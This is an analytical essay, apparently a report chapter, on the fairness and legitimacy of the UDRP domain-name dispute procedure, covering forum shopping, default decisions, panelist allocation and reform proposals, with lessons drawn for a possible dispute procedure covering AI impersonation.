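eResolution closed in December 2001. Geist blamed forum shopping, but INTA, the trademark owners' association, replied that its bankruptcy could have had other causes, as Kesan and Gallo (2003), in *ICANN/UDRP Performance*, report. eResolution may also have received weaker complaints. Mueller (2002), in *Success by Default*, found that only 63% of cases there relied on a registered trademark, compared with 86% at WIPO, and that most types of complaint without one failed about twice as often. By his figures, this would add only three or four points to eResolution's loss rate, far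 less than the 20-point gap in contested cases. Its panelists probably did read the policy differently. Mueller thought they kept closer to its wording, but the win rates can't show who read it correctly.

INTA also objected to treating a 50% win rate as normal, since the UDRP exists to deal with abuse. Adjibi and colleagues report that M. Scott Donahey and his co-authors rejected the charge of forum shopping too. Donahey and Palaniswamy (2000) disclose in *The ICANN Cybersquatting Decisions #4* that Donahey was a panelist for both WIPO and eResolution. He therefore had an interest in defending the system, but also in the survival of eResolution, which critics saw as the system's victim.

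Kesan and Gallo tested whether speed might explain complainants' choice of dispute provider better than bias. Using 2,861 cases, they estimated how complainants' recent win rate and the average case duration at each provider affected its chance of being chosen. If complainants were looking for friendly panels, a higher win rate at WIPO should have brought it more cases, but in the model it brought slightly fewer. Longer cases drove complainants away from Forum and eResolution, as one would expect, but seemed to attract them to WIPO, which is hard to believe.

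Kesan and Gallo concluded that speed mattered more than bias. Their model is weak evidence for either side, because including win rates and durations improved its predictions by only 2.4% on a standard measure of fit.

### Respondents who never answer

Defaults are more useful than win rates for finding wrong decisions, because the panel hears only one side when the respondent doesn't answer. In *Success by Default*, Mueller found that respondents defaulted in 52% of 3,362 decided cases and that complainants won 96% of those defaults. Respondents who answered won 33% of the time.

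Many of the silent respondents were cybersquatters with no defence, but Mueller thought others were honest. An Italian software company registered openmail.com in 1997 and used it to offer email accounts. Hewlett-Packard, which owned the OpenMail trademark, filed a complaint and won after the company failed to reply. Mueller found no sign that the company had tried to sell Hewlett-Packard the name. Hewlett-Packard also filed a complaint over openview.com, but the holder, who resold its OpenView software, replied and won.

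Mueller roughly estimated that a quarter of defaults contained no solid evidence of bad faith except the respondent's silence. Complainants lost only 4% of defaults, so they would have won at least 21% of them without solid evidence. That is about 11% of all decisions, since 52% were defaults (0.21 × 0.52). None of the other studies comes as close to an error rate, but Mueller could judge only from the written decisions, and a short one may leave out evidence that the holder was a cybersquatter.

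Annette Kur, of the Max Planck Institute in Munich, surveyed decisions herself and was more positive. According to Kesan and Gallo, she thought fears that large companies would misuse the procedure were largely unfounded, because respondents with a plausible defense had a good chance of winning. She and Mueller could both be right if most of the honest respondents who lost never presented a defense.

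Defaults also influenced later cases. Complainants had won all 20 of the decisions panels cited most often, and the respondent had defaulted in 16 of them. Panels were therefore taking many of their principles from cases in which nobody had argued for the holder. The same could easily happen in an AI procedure, where most of the first respondents may be swindlers who ignore the complaint. A comedian who answered a complaint a year later would then be judged by principles that panels had developed in cases against swindlers. Panels should give default decisions little weight as precedents.

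### Who gets the cases

In 2010 the lawyer Zak Muscovitch published a count of Forum's panelist appointments. One panelist had heard about 966 of its nearly 10,000 cases. Domain Name Wire pointed out that the panelist would have earned close to $1 million if Forum paid $1,000 per case, as WIPO did.

Ettedgui (2012) updated the count for Muscovitch's website in *2012 Domain Name Dispute Study*. Between March 2010 and July 2012, seven of Forum's 136 panelists heard 1,921 of its 4,144 cases. By his figures, those seven rejected 5.5% of complaints, while Forum's other panelists rejected 12.2%.

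That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that Forum picked panelists for their views. Ettedgui didn't separate out three-member panels, which reject more complaints. Only two of the 192 cases heard by one of the seven had three-member panels, so the other panelists probably had more than their share of difficult cases. Forum told ICANN that some panelists were far more available than others. A commenter on Geist (2010), *Study on NAF Domain Name Dispute Resolution Finds Disproportionate Panelist Allocation*, suggested that most cases and the busiest panelists were American. But 70 of the 136 panelists were American, so nationality can't explain why seven panelists heard nearly half the cases.

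WIPO had the opposite pattern. Domain Name Wire (2010) found that eight of its ten busiest panelists were in the quarter of panelists who ruled for complainants least often. The busiest panelist had heard 293 cases, less than a third as many as the busiest at Forum. WIPO said it considered experience and relevant expertise when appointing panelists, so its busiest panelists may have received harder cases.

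The patterns at Forum and WIPO could both come from how each dispute provider distributes easy and difficult cases. Forum's pattern doesn't prove bias toward complainants, because by the same reasoning WIPO's would prove bias against them, and hardly anyone accuses WIPO of that. Concentrating appointments is still a bad idea, because a panelist who gets over a hundred cases a year from one provider could lose a good deal of income by displeasing it.

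Panelists may also have interests outside the dispute provider. Among the 20 busiest panelists at each provider, Adjibi and colleagues found 46 intellectual property lawyers, 18 of them at firms that also represented complainants. In nine disputes, the panelist's firm went on to represent the same complainant in other cases, typically about three years later. This is little evidence of bias, though ICANN could reasonably set clearer rules on conflicts of interest.

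### Lawyers who switch dispute providers

Adjibi and colleagues also did the largest study of forum shopping, using the same 90,153 decisions they had used to measure delays. They studied complainants' legal representatives, because most complainants file only once and have no track record to learn from. Nameshield, the busiest representative, handled 2,631 disputes.

Representatives who always used the same dispute provider accounted for 44% of represented disputes. Another 48% involved representatives who constantly alternated between dispute providers. Adjibi and colleagues tested 291 of these as follows:

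1. They trained a separate logistic regression for each representative, a model that estimates the probability of each possible choice.
2. They gave the model the number of disputed names, the parties' locations, the number of panelists requested, and the representative's win rate and average case length with each dispute provider over the previous quarter.
3. They trained it on the first 80% of the representative's disputes and tested it on the rest. For the 256 who had at least ten disputes, the median accuracy score (F1, which has a maximum of 100%) was 89%.
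4. They checked whether the estimated probability of choosing a dispute provider rose with the representative's past win rate there.

It did for 169 of the 291, with an average correlation of 0.35 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Those 169 handled 26,622 disputes. Adjibi and colleagues added 355 disputes from representatives who had moved permanently to a new dispute provider right after a loss, bringing the total to 26,977, or 34% of all disputes with a legal representative. The share was about the same for disputes after January 2020.

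The figure of one third is best read as an upper limit, because it includes every dispute these representatives handled, even those in which the language or the client's location determined the choice. The past win rate was also one of the model's inputs, so the test is partly circular. Even if win rates had no real influence, the model would give them a positive weight about half the time by chance, and the estimated probabilities would then tend to rise with them. Since 169 is 58% of 291, it would help to know how many representatives had a negative correlation.

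The permanent moves are better evidence, although they involve few disputes. Of 218 representatives who moved, 62 had just lost a case. If losing had no effect on moving, and representatives lost about 8% of their cases, only about 17 would have moved right after a loss (218 × 0.08). Some of these representatives may have lost more often than average, but probably not often enough to account for 62, so losing does seem to lead at least some of them to move.

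#### Why this doesn't show that panels are biased

A lawyer may win more often with one dispute provider because she sends it her easiest cases. Suppose she uses Forum for obvious misspellings of American brands and WIPO for disputes over ordinary words. Her win rate would be higher at Forum even if both providers' panels were equally fair. If her clients then brought her more misspelling cases, she would use Forum more, and the model would show her choices following her past wins.

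Forum shopping also depends on lawyers' beliefs, which can be wrong. A lawyer who leaves WIPO after an unlucky loss is looking for a friendlier panel but may not find one. Dispute providers also advertise to trademark lawyers through newsletters and seminars, and Adjibi and colleagues didn't test whether this affected the choice of provider. They left the question of whether panels had decided cases fairly to future research.

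Recent market shares don't follow win rates closely either. According to GigaLaw's *Domain Dispute Digest* (2025), complainants won 97.8% of the names decided by the Czech Arbitration Court in the second quarter of 2025, 95.4% at WIPO and 92.9% at Forum. Yet the Czech Arbitration Court issued only 11% of the decisions, and it would presumably receive more cases if lawyers considered only their chances of winning.

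### How hard cases end up with three panelists

Respondents do much better before three panelists in the newer data too. Adjibi and colleagues found these win rates for complainants:

| Panel | Respondent defaulted | Respondent took part |
|---|---|---|
| One panelist | Above 95% at most dispute providers | Above 70%, except 63.2% at the Canadian dispute provider |
| Three panelists | Above 70% at most dispute providers | Below 50% |

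But a party has to request a three-member panel and pay for it. Respondents do so when they have a defense worth the money, and complainants when they expect a close result. CircleID's *8 Facts About 3 Member Panels in UDRP Cases* (2016) puts the share of WIPO cases with three-member panels at about 5.5%. Adjibi and colleagues examined ten cases brought against domain holders with unusually good records, and three-member panels had decided nine of them.

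An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose complainants file 1,000 cases. In 850 the evidence is clear, and complainants win 98% of those. The other 150 are close, and complainants win 40% of them. Assume that the number of panelists does not affect the outcome.

| Group | Clear cases | Close cases | Complainants win | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, one panelist | 700 | 25 | 696 | 96% |
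| Contested, one panelist | 150 | 75 | 177 | 79% |
| Contested, three panelists | 0 | 50 | 20 | 40% |

Complainants win 92% of single-panelist cases (873 of 950) and 40% of three-member cases. Leaving out defaults reduces the gap from 52 points to 39. The remaining gap exists only because the parties sent close cases to three panelists, so it is not evidence that single panelists are biased.

Real panels may still differ. In Geist's contested cases, complainants won 68% of the time before single panelists and 46% before three-member panels. With the example's win rates for clear and close cases, identical panels would produce those figures if 48% of the single-panelist cases and 10% of the three-member cases were clear. If 30% of the three-member cases were clear instead, identical panels would have ruled for complainants in 57% of them (0.30 × 98% + 0.70 × 40%), leaving 11 of the 22 points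 unexplained. None of these studies measured how difficult the cases were before the panels decided them, so nobody knows which scenario is closer to the truth.

### Complaints brought in bad faith

Adjibi and colleagues counted 596 findings of reverse domain name hijacking, about 0.7% of the decisions they studied. In 490 of them, the domain name was identical to the trademark. Panels, which could give more than one reason, most often said that the complainant had no evidence of bad-faith registration (351 cases) or had acquired its trademark long after the holder registered the name (290). In 169 cases, the complainant had first tried to buy the name.

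The rate may be rising. GigaLaw reports findings in 1.3% of decisions in the second quarter of 2025, but its list has 27 domain names from 25 cases, so the share of decisions is closer to 1.2%. Those names made up about 18% of the 153 that complainants failed to win that quarter. GigaLaw's founder, who represents parties in these disputes, calls bad-faith complaints "incredibly uncommon".

But the findings probably understate abuse. ICANN has no guidelines on when a panel should make such a finding, and Adjibi and colleagues say panelists often avoid it. Domain holders have little reason to argue for a finding that brings them no money. Some give up their names after a threatening letter, before anyone files a complaint. A panel is also less likely to notice that a complaint is abusive if the holder doesn't respond and point out what is wrong with it.

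Complainants can still misuse the procedure to try to take a domain name from its legitimate holder, which is known as reverse domain name hijacking. CircleID's *Older Than the Trademark* (2026) describes a complaint over ceoathlete.com, registered in 2016. The complainant's trademark dated from 2025, and its lawyer ignored the gap. The panel found reverse domain name hijacking even though the holder had not responded. In another case, a company offered $2,201 for planetharvest.com, registered in 1999. The holder asked for $100,000, and the company filed a complaint citing that reply as evidence of bad faith. The company lost, and the panel called the case a textbook example of hijacking.

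An AI procedure would need a similar finding for a politician who complains about an obvious joke. The dates would help less, though, because the finance minister's likeness existed before the comedian imitated it, whereas Planet Harvest's trademark was 26 years newer than the domain name.

### Proposed cures

#### Random assignment

Mueller objected in *Rough Justice* that under random assignment a slow or expensive dispute provider would keep getting cases, so ICANN would have to regulate prices and performance. Adjibi and colleagues suggest scoring providers on objective measures and sending more cases to those that score well. This could work if the score covered punctuality and the quality of the written reasons but left out who won. Forum's seven busy panelists are a good reason to choose panelists at random as well.

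#### Choice by the registrar

Mueller preferred to let each registrar choose the dispute provider for the names it sells. Registrars want to keep their customers' names safe, but trademark owners are customers too, so he thought their incentives were more balanced. A holder who disliked the choice could move to another registrar before any dispute arose. But a registrar might attract cybersquatters by choosing a provider that rarely ruled against them. This arrangement would also be awkward when a complaint covers names at several registrars, which happened in about 2% of the disputes that Adjibi and colleagues studied.

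#### Three panelists for every contested case

Geist recommended this because it would reduce the dispute provider's influence and make panelists justify their views to each other. It could also reduce honest mistakes. If each panelist is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). The improvement would be smaller in practice, because panelists with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, and it would disappear if all three shared the same bias.

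WIPO charges $4,000 for a three-member panel and $1,500 for a single panelist. In the invented example, giving three panelists to the other 225 contested cases would cost an extra $562,500. It wouldn't change the complainants' win rate, because the example assumes that both kinds of panel decide alike. People who expect three-member panels to bring the win rate down to 46% would therefore be disappointed, even if the change worked well.

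#### Penalties

Mueller proposed in *Success by Default* that complainants post a $1,000 bond. A complainant who won, or whose opponent defaulted, would get it back. If the respondent answered and the complaint failed, the respondent would receive the bond. The money would help pay for a defense and give honest respondents a reason to answer.

The $1,000 bond would discourage weak complaints much more than strong ones. A complainant with a 5% chance of losing would expect to forfeit $50, and one with a 60% chance would expect to forfeit $600. But $600 is little to a company that might otherwise have to pay $100,000 for the name. A film star's agent could also easily afford the bond, while the French teacher might not be able to spare the money even for two months. An AI procedure could waive the bond for someone's first complaint and raise it for complainants who had recently lost several.

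### Who would have the advantage in an AI procedure

If complainants chose the dispute provider, those who file often would benefit most. In Adjibi and colleagues' data, the 0.29% of complainants who had each filed more than 100 disputes brought 23% of the cases. In an AI procedure, the frequent filers would probably be talent agencies and large companies. They would learn which panelists took a narrow view of parody, and a dispute provider that wanted their business would have a reason to appoint those panelists. The teacher would file only once and so would not gain this knowledge, but might still benefit from panels that leaned toward complainants. Those panels would be more likely to rule against the comedian.

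If the AI company chooses and pays the dispute provider, the procedure could favour respondents instead. The AI company is the respondent when its chatbot falsely accuses the accountant of embezzlement, and in every other complaint about that chatbot. This could be worse than forum shopping under the UDRP, because an AI company that disliked a provider's decisions could take away every case about its products. The most frequent complainant in Adjibi and colleagues' data, Philip Morris, could take away only its own cases, which numbered 930, or about 1% of the total.

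Disputes between users are harder to predict. A platform that chose the dispute provider might prefer one that removed videos readily, to avoid trouble with regulators, or one that left popular videos online. It would probably also want a cheap provider, which could mean panelists who spent little time on each case. The comedian and the minister would both have reason to distrust a decision-maker the platform could replace.

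In the EU, users choose the dispute body and platforms pay most of the cost, so a body that wants more cases has a reason to favour users. The high share of default decisions makes it hard to tell whether any body has done this. For AI disputes, having an independent office assign cases at random is better than letting either side choose the body. The office should also control the contracts with dispute bodies, so that an AI company can't threaten to end one after losing too many cases.

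### Testing for bias with random assignment

Random assignment would also help show whether the choice of dispute provider affects the outcome, which 25 years of win rates haven't shown. Each provider would receive a similar mix of easy and difficult cases, so a lasting difference in results would have to come from the providers or their panelists. Researchers would need about 330 contested cases from each provider to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between win rates of 75% and 65%, and about 1,400 to detect one between 70% and 65%.

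Forum or WIPO could assign a year's cases at random among panelists who speak the right language and have no conflict of interest. ICANN wouldn't have to change the UDRP first, because dispute providers already appoint single panelists. If all panelists decided alike and complainants won 92% of the time, about 95% of panelists with 100 cases each should find for the complainant in 87% to 97% of them. A much wider spread would mean that the result depended on which panelist got the case.

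To test the effect of panel size, the researchers would take contested cases in which neither party had asked for three panelists and assign three to a random half, without charging the parties extra. If complainants won about as often before three panelists as before one, most of the historical gap would probably be due to which cases the parties chose to send to three. If complainants won much less often before three, Geist's criticism would be much stronger.

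Random assignment can't reveal a bias that every panelist shares. Administrators of a procedure for AI disputes could check for one by including a few test cases with known answers from the start, without telling the panelists which cases were tests. In some of these, an honest respondent would stay silent.

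## Whether a private procedure is legitimate

Random assignment could show that panels are fair, but a comedian who lost to the finance minister before a fair panel could still ask what right a private body had to judge his video. A procedure is legitimate if it gives people like him a good reason to accept a decision they think is wrong. A court can point to the authority of the state. A private panel can appeal to four other grounds:

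1. Consent: the loser agreed to the procedure in advance.
2. Fair rule-making: people on every side had a say in the rules.
3. Review by courts: a public judge can correct the panel's mistakes.
4. Accepted results: both sides have come to trust the decisions.

### Consent to a clause nobody can negotiate

Everyone who registers a .com name agrees to the UDRP. Customers can't negotiate its terms or find better ones elsewhere, because ICANN makes every registrar use the same ones. Froomkin, a law professor, objected to this in *A Catalog of Critical Process Failures; Progress on Substance; More Work Needed* in October 1999, while ICANN was taking comments on the draft policy. Some registrars were already competing by offering customers better terms, and he thought ICANN might break competition law by making them stop. He was also helping to set up a dispute provider, and he told readers to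 discount his comments on that subject.

The obligation is also one-sided. Sorkin (2001) points out in *Judicial Review of ICANN Domain Name Dispute Decisions* that domain holders must take part, while trademark owners have no contract with the registrar and can go straight to court. An owner who loses can still sue, and some panels have allowed a second complaint about the same name.

Jay Sallen lost corinthians.com in a WIPO case to Corinthians Licenciamentos, a company with rights in the name of a Brazilian football club. When he sued in the United States, the company argued that he had waived any right to the name under American law by accepting the UDRP in his registration agreement. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, let his lawsuit go ahead in 2001.

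That is a sensible limit. The UDRP leaves both sides free to go to court, so a domain holder who accepts it hardly gives up the protection of the law. A non-negotiable clause may be enough to make the holder answer a complaint, but it is a weak reason to treat the panel's decision as final.

### Who wrote the rules in 1999

Who wrote a rule matters more when customers can't negotiate it. ICANN had promised to make policy from the bottom up, with businesses, engineers, governments and ordinary users taking part. The UDRP was the first test of this approach, which ICANN calls the multistakeholder model.

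Kathryn Kleiman, who helped found ICANN's group for noncommercial users and sat on the team that finished the policy, gives an insider's account in *Crash Goes ICANN's Multistakeholder Model* (2020). WIPO's supporters wanted ICANN to adopt WIPO's proposals quickly, before ICANN had finished creating the bodies that were supposed to review them. At a meeting in Berlin, internet users objected so strongly that the board held off and a working group examined the proposals.

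The argument resumed in Santiago in August 1999. Noncommercial domain holders, including the American Library Association, told the board that WIPO's rules still didn't protect people with a legitimate use for a name. The board compromised by adopting the policy but suspending it while a small team drafted more protections. That team wrote the list of defenses that holders still rely on, including the one for fair and noncommercial use, which can let critics keep their domain names.

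Froomkin, who joined the drafting team partway through, was much less impressed with the process. Froomkin complained that:

- the working group lacked a representative from every part of ICANN, as its own rules required;
- its chair promised to include him but never formally did, and then wrote the group's report alone;
- the board took as its starting point a different text, which a group of registrars had paid for and prepared largely in secret;
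- everyone on the small drafting team was North American, and ICANN told them to comment only on a few subjects; and
- the public had 14 days to comment on the full text, which was the only chance most people outside the registrars ever got.

Kleiman describes the same team as diverse. It may have been diverse in the interests its members represented, but it had no one from Asia, Africa, Europe or Latin America, so it was a poor choice to write rules for the whole world. Froomkin worried that nobody involved knew how the rules would work in large parts of it.

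Froomkin still thought the draft was "unquestionably an improvement over its predecessors". Earlier in 1999, he had also told ICANN that WIPO's provisions against cybersquatting would, with some fine-tuning, significantly improve on the policy then in use. The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to. A few outsiders did change the rules, but only at a late stage and on a limited number of points.

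In a longer article, Froomkin objected on constitutional grounds. If the US Department of Commerce had written rules for domain names itself, it would have had to publish them for comment and defend them in court. He argued that it avoided both by leaving the job to ICANN. This objection wouldn't apply to AI companies that wrote a procedure on their own initiative, but it could apply if a government pressed them to adopt rules that it couldn't lawfully impose itself.

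### Why American judges decide afresh

When two companies agree to arbitration, American courts rarely overturn the result. Sorkin lists the four grounds in the Federal Arbitration Act for setting aside an award: corruption or fraud, evident bias, misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, and arbitrators exceeding their powers. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law isn't one of them. Courts defer because the parties wanted a final answer and often chose arbitrators who knew their industry. If judges had treated UDRP decisions the same way, the right to go to court would have been worth little.

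After Dan Parisi lost netlearning.com in a UDRP proceeding, he asked a federal court to declare that he was entitled to it. The trademark owner replied that he was improperly trying to overturn an arbitration award. In *Parisi v. Netlearning, Inc.* (2001), Judge Leonie Brinkema of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected this argument, finding that the Federal Arbitration Act's restrictions "do not apply to civil actions challenging UDRP panel decisions".

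Sorkin agreed that courts should decide these disputes afresh. He had dissented as a panelist in Parisi's case, so he wasn't a neutral observer, but his reasons are good. Panels work quickly and from documents, and they often seem reluctant to examine disputed facts or difficult questions of policy.

An appeals court reached the same conclusion two years later. Eric Dluhos had registered leestrasberg.com, which contains the name of a famous acting teacher. He challenged a UDRP decision, and a lower court dismissed the challenge under the Act's deferential standard. According to Millstein, Pisacreta and Neuburger (2003), in *e-Commerce Docket Sheet*, the appeals court held that the lower court was wrong to apply that standard because a UDRP proceeding isn't arbitration under the Act.

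#### The city of Barcelona

A court that decides the dispute afresh can reverse the result. A WIPO panelist ordered an American company to transfer barcelona.com to Barcelona's city council. The company sued in August 2000, within the ten business days that the UDRP allows, under the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act. That US law mainly helps trademark owners, but it also lets a domain holder ask for a name back if a trademark owner has overreached.

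The trial judge sided with the city too, because it had trademark rights in Spain. A federal appeals court unanimously reversed that judgment in *Barcelona.com, Incorporated v. Excelentisimo Ayuntamiento de Barcelona* (Niemeyer, 2003). It held that the judge should have applied American trademark law, which doesn't let a city own its plain geographical name as a trademark. The company won on the same facts because the appeals court applied a different country's law.

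#### An English court without a claim to hear

The same company might have lost in an English court. In 2015 the High Court in London considered a claim by Yoyo.Email, which had lost rbs.email and several similar names to the Royal Bank of Scotland under the UDRP. Yoyo.Email asked the court to declare that it hadn't acted in bad faith.

The court refused. It held that the UDRP's clause about going to court doesn't create a legal claim or make an English court an appeal body for UDRP panels. A domain holder needs a right under English law that the trademark owner has violated, and losing a UDRP case doesn't create one. American holders have such a right only because Congress gave it to them.

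WIPO and ICA acknowledge a concern that, in several countries, domain name holders who lose may have no claim to take to court. Trademark owners seldom have this problem, because if they lose they can still sue for infringement, a claim recognized in most of the world.

#### Ten business days to find a lawyer

Even a holder who has a legal claim may find it hard to sue in time. The complainant chooses which of the two permitted courts it will accept, and the holder has to sue there to stop the transfer. If the company in the phishing example had chosen the court at the American registrar's location, an honest holder in Brazil would have needed an American lawyer within ten business days.

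Froomkin predicted this difficulty. He thought ten business days was so short that holders would have to hire a lawyer before the panel decided, which would cancel much of the saving from avoiding court. He asked for 20 or 30 days. A trademark owner who loses has no such deadline. Froomkin also noticed that the deadline would be harsher in some countries than in others. An American plaintiff can file a rough complaint quickly and correct it later, but according to a legal treatise Froomkin cited, a complaint in Mexico can't be refiled once drafted. A Mexican holder might therefore have to prepare a whole lawsuit before knowing whether it would be necessary.

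Going to court is also expensive. Adjibi and colleagues found that American cybersquatting cases often cost around $100,000. WIPO and ICA say that UDRP cases very rarely reach a national court, even in the United States. Most losers have no defense worth taking to a judge, so the low number doesn't prove that cost is stopping them, but it isn't evidence that they were satisfied either. Court review protects a company with a valuable domain name and access to an American court, but it is close to useless for a hobbyist in a country whose law offers no suitable claim.

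### When the winner has immunity

Court review can fail altogether if the complainant is a UN agency or another intergovernmental organisation with immunity from lawsuits. The arbitration in ICANN's draft rules of June 2026 would work like this:

1. The dispute provider sends the holder the complaint, with a warning that the organisation may claim immunity if the holder goes to court.
2. If the organisation wins, the holder has ten business days to request arbitration or file a lawsuit.
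3. If the holder sues and the court declines to hear the case because of the immunity, the holder gets another ten business days to request arbitration.
4. The registrar keeps the name locked while the arbitrators decide the dispute afresh. Their decision is final.
5. The registrar carries out the decision within five business days, and the original dispute provider adds a note about it to the panel's published decision.

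The third step is generous because a holder who tries a court first can still arbitrate. However, the holder must pay an initial fee.

The arbitrators would also need a country's law to apply. The two sides could agree on one. If they didn't, the organisation could choose the law of the registrar's country or the holder's country, and if neither country's law provided a claim, the arbitrators would settle the question under their own institution's rules. This would solve Yoyo.Email's problem for someone who lost a name to a UN agency, but not for someone who lost one to a bank. It would also let the side that has just won choose the law, which is hard to justify. Letting the holder choose would have been fairer, or ICANN could have fixed the choice in advance.

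### A review that keeps not starting

Changing the rules for everyone else would require ICANN to review the UDRP. It committed itself to a review in 2011. The council responsible for policy on generic endings then postponed the next steps by 18 months in February 2023, by six months in October 2024 and by another six in May 2025. By June 2026 the review still had no new charter and no starting date, according to CircleID's *UDRP Review Is a Test of the MSM*, an article by the lawyer Philip Corwin. (MSM is short for the multistakeholder model.)

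WIPO and ICA wrote their report to assist such a review, and received 80 comments on the first version. The table shows the progress their team of 16 specialists made on the subjects that matter most for legitimacy.

| Subject | What the team agreed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | An appeal inside the UDRP is desirable in principle | Who would hear it, and whether its rulings would bind later panels |
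| Penalties | ICANN should not make losers pay | Nothing, though the team supported the aim of deterring abuse |
| Free speech | The policy already protects it | Whether to change the wording |
| Panelists | Decisions should name a panelist who dissents | How to appoint and accredit panelists, and whether they may also represent parties |
| Withdrawn complaints | Both parties should have to consent | Nothing |

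The team rejected penalties mainly because they would be hard to collect, especially from cybersquatters. That reason is weaker for an honest domain holder, who would be collecting from the company that filed the bad complaint.

#### The case for an appeal

Adding an appeal had the widest support of any reform. An appeal would help holders in countries whose courts won't hear their cases, and it would cost far less than a lawsuit abroad. It could also settle questions on which panels disagree.

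The details of an appeal are harder to settle. The team considered allowing appeals only from decisions by a single panelist, because three new panelists may reach a different answer from the first three without reaching a better one. If each dispute provider ran its own appeals, their decisions might contradict each other. A single appeal body would avoid this, and the report suggests WIPO as a candidate. Choosing WIPO, however, would give the busiest dispute provider a good deal of influence over its competitors. The team also saw no good way to stop someone who lost an appeal from going to court, so some members didn't think an appeal was urgent.

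Corwin considers a right of appeal the most valuable reform. He would require panelists at every dispute provider to follow WIPO's guide to past decisions, and would let a party appeal when a panel had materially departed from it. This would make results more consistent, but it would also turn panelists' habits into binding rules. ICANN would first need to put the guide through its normal process for making policy, so that the people bound by it had a say.

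#### Who should lead the reform

Kleiman describes a comment in which she and five others raised deep concerns about WIPO's role in writing the report and about some of its main recommendations. Her co-signers included Mitch Stoltz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the law professors Christine Farley and Rebecca Tushnet. WIPO and ICA list Farley and Tushnet among the outside experts they invited to share their views, but being consulted evidently didn't resolve the two professors' concerns about WIPO's role.

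Corwin thinks the report is useful but says ICANN shouldn't treat it as a blueprint, because nothing in ICANN's bylaws gives the team any authority. He also points out that ICA's members, unlike other domain name holders, profit from high resale prices. That point carries some weight because he helped found ICA and was its first lawyer.

He argues more broadly that the delay tests ICANN's whole way of governing. The United States handed the domain name system to a private body in the 1990s, when many people expected governments to play a smaller part in such matters. Governments today are much keener to control the internet, and he thinks ICANN has to show that its model still works. At a meeting of registrars and registries in Manchester in April 2026, organizers planned a panel on reviewing the UDRP, but no registrar or registry representative was willing to take part.

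Some of this reluctance may come from satisfaction with the policy. Corwin has heard people say that the policy works and should be left alone, and that the previous review took too long and achieved too little. He co-chaired that review and answers that the UDRP would be easier to study because its decisions are already public. The delay still damages ICANN's claim to make rules fairly. A handful of people wrote the policy's main terms in 1999, and holders who have registered names since then have never had a proper chance to change them.

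### Trust earned through published decisions

The UDRP's defenders can argue that its results matter more than its origins. Smith and Wilbers (2005), in *The UDRP*, called it a proven success after some 13,000 cases, and it has since handled many times that number. Countries such as Brazil also adopted similar procedures without having to, which is better evidence of trust. Beckham and Penna trace Brazil's procedure back to the UDRP.

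Publishing the decisions probably helped. In *How Did a UDRP Jurisprudence Come to be Built*, Levine recalls that the first panelists had almost no law to draw on except a few American cases and one from the United Kingdom. Panels later changed their views, which he attributes to persuasive arguments by respondents and their lawyers. A respondent's lawyer can read the old decisions, explain why one was wrong and convince the next panel. If the decisions had been confidential, as they usually are in commercial arbitration, each new respondent would have had no earlier decisions to work from.

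This shows that the procedure can correct itself when respondents take part, but not that domain holders trust it after losing, since most of the praise comes from people who administer the procedure, decide its cases or use it regularly. A survey of people who answered a complaint and lost would be better evidence. If many of them thought their hearing was fair, the UDRP would have a strong claim to legitimacy despite its weak beginnings.

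### A procedure written by AI companies

A new AI procedure wouldn't have a 25-year record of decisions, so it would have to rely on the other three grounds until it had earned some trust.

Users of AI services would consent much as domain holders do, by accepting terms they can't change. Complainants would consent by filing. The main difference is that an AI company accused over its own chatbot would have agreed to rules it wrote.

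#### Who would draft the rules

The domain name system once used a dispute procedure that a company wrote alone. Before ICANN existed, Network Solutions registered domain names for the US government and was repeatedly drawn into disputes between trademark owners and its own customers. Kleiman recounts that it drafted a dispute policy in private with its lawyers. The policy did not let a domain name holder argue parody or that it was in an entirely different business, so a small internet provider could lose its name to a company that sold something unrelated. Network Solutions was mostly trying to avoid trouble from trademark owners.

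An AI company would face similar pressure. It might satisfy politicians and film studios, which can sue or lobby, at the expense of comedians, who usually can't. It would also be tempted to protect itself in cases about its own chatbot. Mok's argument for sharing power therefore applies to AI companies. The outsiders should have votes on the drafting body, and at least some of them should come from outside North America and Europe. They should also join at the beginning, because in 1999 the noncommercial users had to correct a text that others had nearly finished.

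ICANN couldn't easily run a procedure for AI disputes. Its bylaws, which Kleiman quotes, forbid it to impose rules on the content that websites and other services carry. When WIPO considered extending the UDRP beyond trademarks in 2001, Froomkin (2001), in *Froomkin comments on WIPO DNS RFC 3*, called the plan premature, wrong in substance and "procedurally illegitimate". An AI procedure would extend the UDRP's approach much further than WIPO's plan.

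#### Who could change them

A fair drafting process does little good if the company can rewrite the rules a year later. ICANN itself has been accused of abandoning consultation. In 2019 its staff privately negotiated a new contract for the .org domain that removed price limits. More than 3,200 people objected during the comment period, but according to Kleiman, ICANN adopted the contract unchanged.

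AI companies change their terms often, so the procedure would need stronger protection than a promise to consult. The companies could agree that changes would take effect only with the drafting body's approval. They could also copy ICANN's rule that the version in force when the complainant files governs the whole case. Otherwise a company about to lose could change the test. To guard against rules that nobody updates, the companies could set a fixed date for the first full review and make somebody outside the companies responsible for starting it.

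#### Whose law on speech

UDRP panels may apply any rules and principles of law they consider applicable. This vague instruction works fairly well because most countries agree about trademarks. It has worked less well for critics' websites. WIPO and ICA report that panels used to follow two different views on these sites, partly because national laws differ, and some observers think the division persists.

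Disagreement over AI impersonation would be much wider. Suppose the comedian has moved to a country that protects political satire, while the finance minister's government punishes people for mocking officials. If the panel applied the law of the minister's country, that government could use the procedure to censor jokes everywhere. If it applied the law of the respondent's country, a swindler could defeat the French teacher's complaint by moving somewhere with weak laws. Letting the winner choose the law, as in ICANN's draft for intergovernmental organisations, would be even worse.

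A narrower rule might avoid the worst results. Froomkin wrote in 1999 that the UDRP should deal with easy cases, by which he usually meant cases where the relevant law is the same in every country involved. Under a similar rule, a panel could order a platform to remove a video worldwide only if the complainant's country and the respondent's country would both forbid it. Nearly every country prohibits investment fraud, so the teacher would win. The minister would lose and would have to ask a court at home for an order that applied only there. Some real victims would also lose, because their countries protect a person's image and the respondent's doesn't. That is a serious drawback, but a private panel has no good authority to choose between two countries' views on speech.

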